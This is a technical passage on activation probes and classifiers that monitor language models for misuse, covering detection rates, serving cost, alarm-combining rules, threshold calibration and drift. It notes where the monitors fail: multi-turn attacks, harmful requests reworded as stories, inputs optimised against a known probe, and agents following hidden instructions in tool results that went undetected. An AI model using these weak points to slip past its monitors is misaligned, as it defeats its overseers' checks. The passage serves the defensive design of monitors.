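| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging dilutes the signal, as it does for whole-prompt perplexity. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and the other 900,000 tokens score −1, the average is still −0.9993. Taking the highest score avoids this and also catches evidence that fades before the last token, but any stretch of a long prompt can then raise a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, in the fourth row, is a compromise between the two. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

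The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of harmful requests rewritten as stories, compared with 14% and 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone who knows a probe can also optimise inputs to lower its score.

Agent sessions are also long, and they mix harmless and harmful steps. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model that carries a memory from token to token. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in validation data. In the test data, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose model reading the text, detected 72.7%. However, the probe was trained on about a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged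 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%.

The probe also slowed the service more than expected for so few operations. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same processor as the model cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

The main comparisons for these three systems use other probes and models that read text as baselines, but not entropy or the norm. Alfano and colleagues normalise each hidden state before passing it to their probe, which discards the norm. Developers' use of probes is therefore good evidence that probes are practical to run and useful alongside text classifiers, but not that they outperformed scalar signals. Entropy would also be an odd choice for detecting misuse, since a model can be as confident when helping with an attack as when doing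 anything else.

These misuse probes are trained on labels for whether a request or response is harmful, so they do not measure representational conflict either. If a model recognises a harmful request and refuses it, the probe should give the request a high score even though the model's answer agrees with its hidden state.

### From several readings to one alarm

A monitor that reads several directions still has to decide whether to raise an alarm. The simplest rule gives each direction its own threshold and raises an alarm if any reading crosses. Suppose there are ten directions and each threshold has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

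1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ = 0.096

or about 9.6%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the same formula for repeated checks during one task and gives limits that hold without independence. Here, the combined rate lies between 1%, if all ten alarms always go off together, and 10%, if they never do. To keep it at 1% whatever the dependence, each threshold would need a rate of 0.1%, which would also make each direction miss more bad cases.

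A conflict alarm should go off only when the readings for both answers are high. If each reading crosses its threshold by mistake 1% of the time, both will do so 0.01% of the time if the errors are independent, and up to 1% of the time if they aren't.

A learned combination replaces the separate thresholds with one score. Anthropic's system takes a weighted sum of the two detectors' raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × text classifier

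If the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one. Unlike a weighted sum of readings from one hidden state, this sum doesn't reduce to a single direction, because the classifier's score comes from another model.

Google DeepMind combines a probe with a language model by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. A prompt passes if it scores below the lower threshold, raises an alarm if it scores above the upper one, and goes to the language model for a decision if it scores in between. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided 8% of cases, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

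A third approach measures how far the readings lie from those in normal use. Let s be the list of readings, μ its average on harmless traffic and Σ the covariance matrix of the readings there. The distance is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Suppose two readings each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If each reading had its own alarm threshold of 2.33, which gives a 1% false-alarm rate for normally distributed readings, neither (2, 2) nor (2, −2) would trigger an alarm. But their Mahalanobis distances from the average are 2.1 and 8.9, because readings that usually move together rarely point in opposite directions. A threshold on this distance can detect combinations that nobody labelled in advance. It can also flag a harmless new topic, and it may miss harmful requests whose readings look ordinary, as the convergence-fingerprint monitor did.

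The false-alarm rate that matters is that of the final alarm, whichever rule an operator chooses. Alfano and colleagues set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's responses, because harmless requests and harmless responses have different score distributions. They then shifted both thresholds together until at most 5% of harmless sessions raised an alarm. Measuring false alarms over whole sessions accounts for any dependence between the readings, so they didn't have to model it.

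Setting the threshold this way takes enough harmless examples. Gao shows that being 95% confident of a false-alarm rate of at most α requires at least

m = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. That is 59 for a rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. Certifying one of the ten thresholds at 0.1% would take 2,995, so it is much cheaper to calibrate the combined alarm directly.

Those guarantees hold only if later traffic resembles the calibration data. Gao tested monitors on an AI agent that read tool results containing hidden malicious instructions. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% for a probe and 20% for a monitor that used only the visible text. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the instructions.

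*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary updates to the guarded model can shift a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while hardly changing its AUROC. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target.
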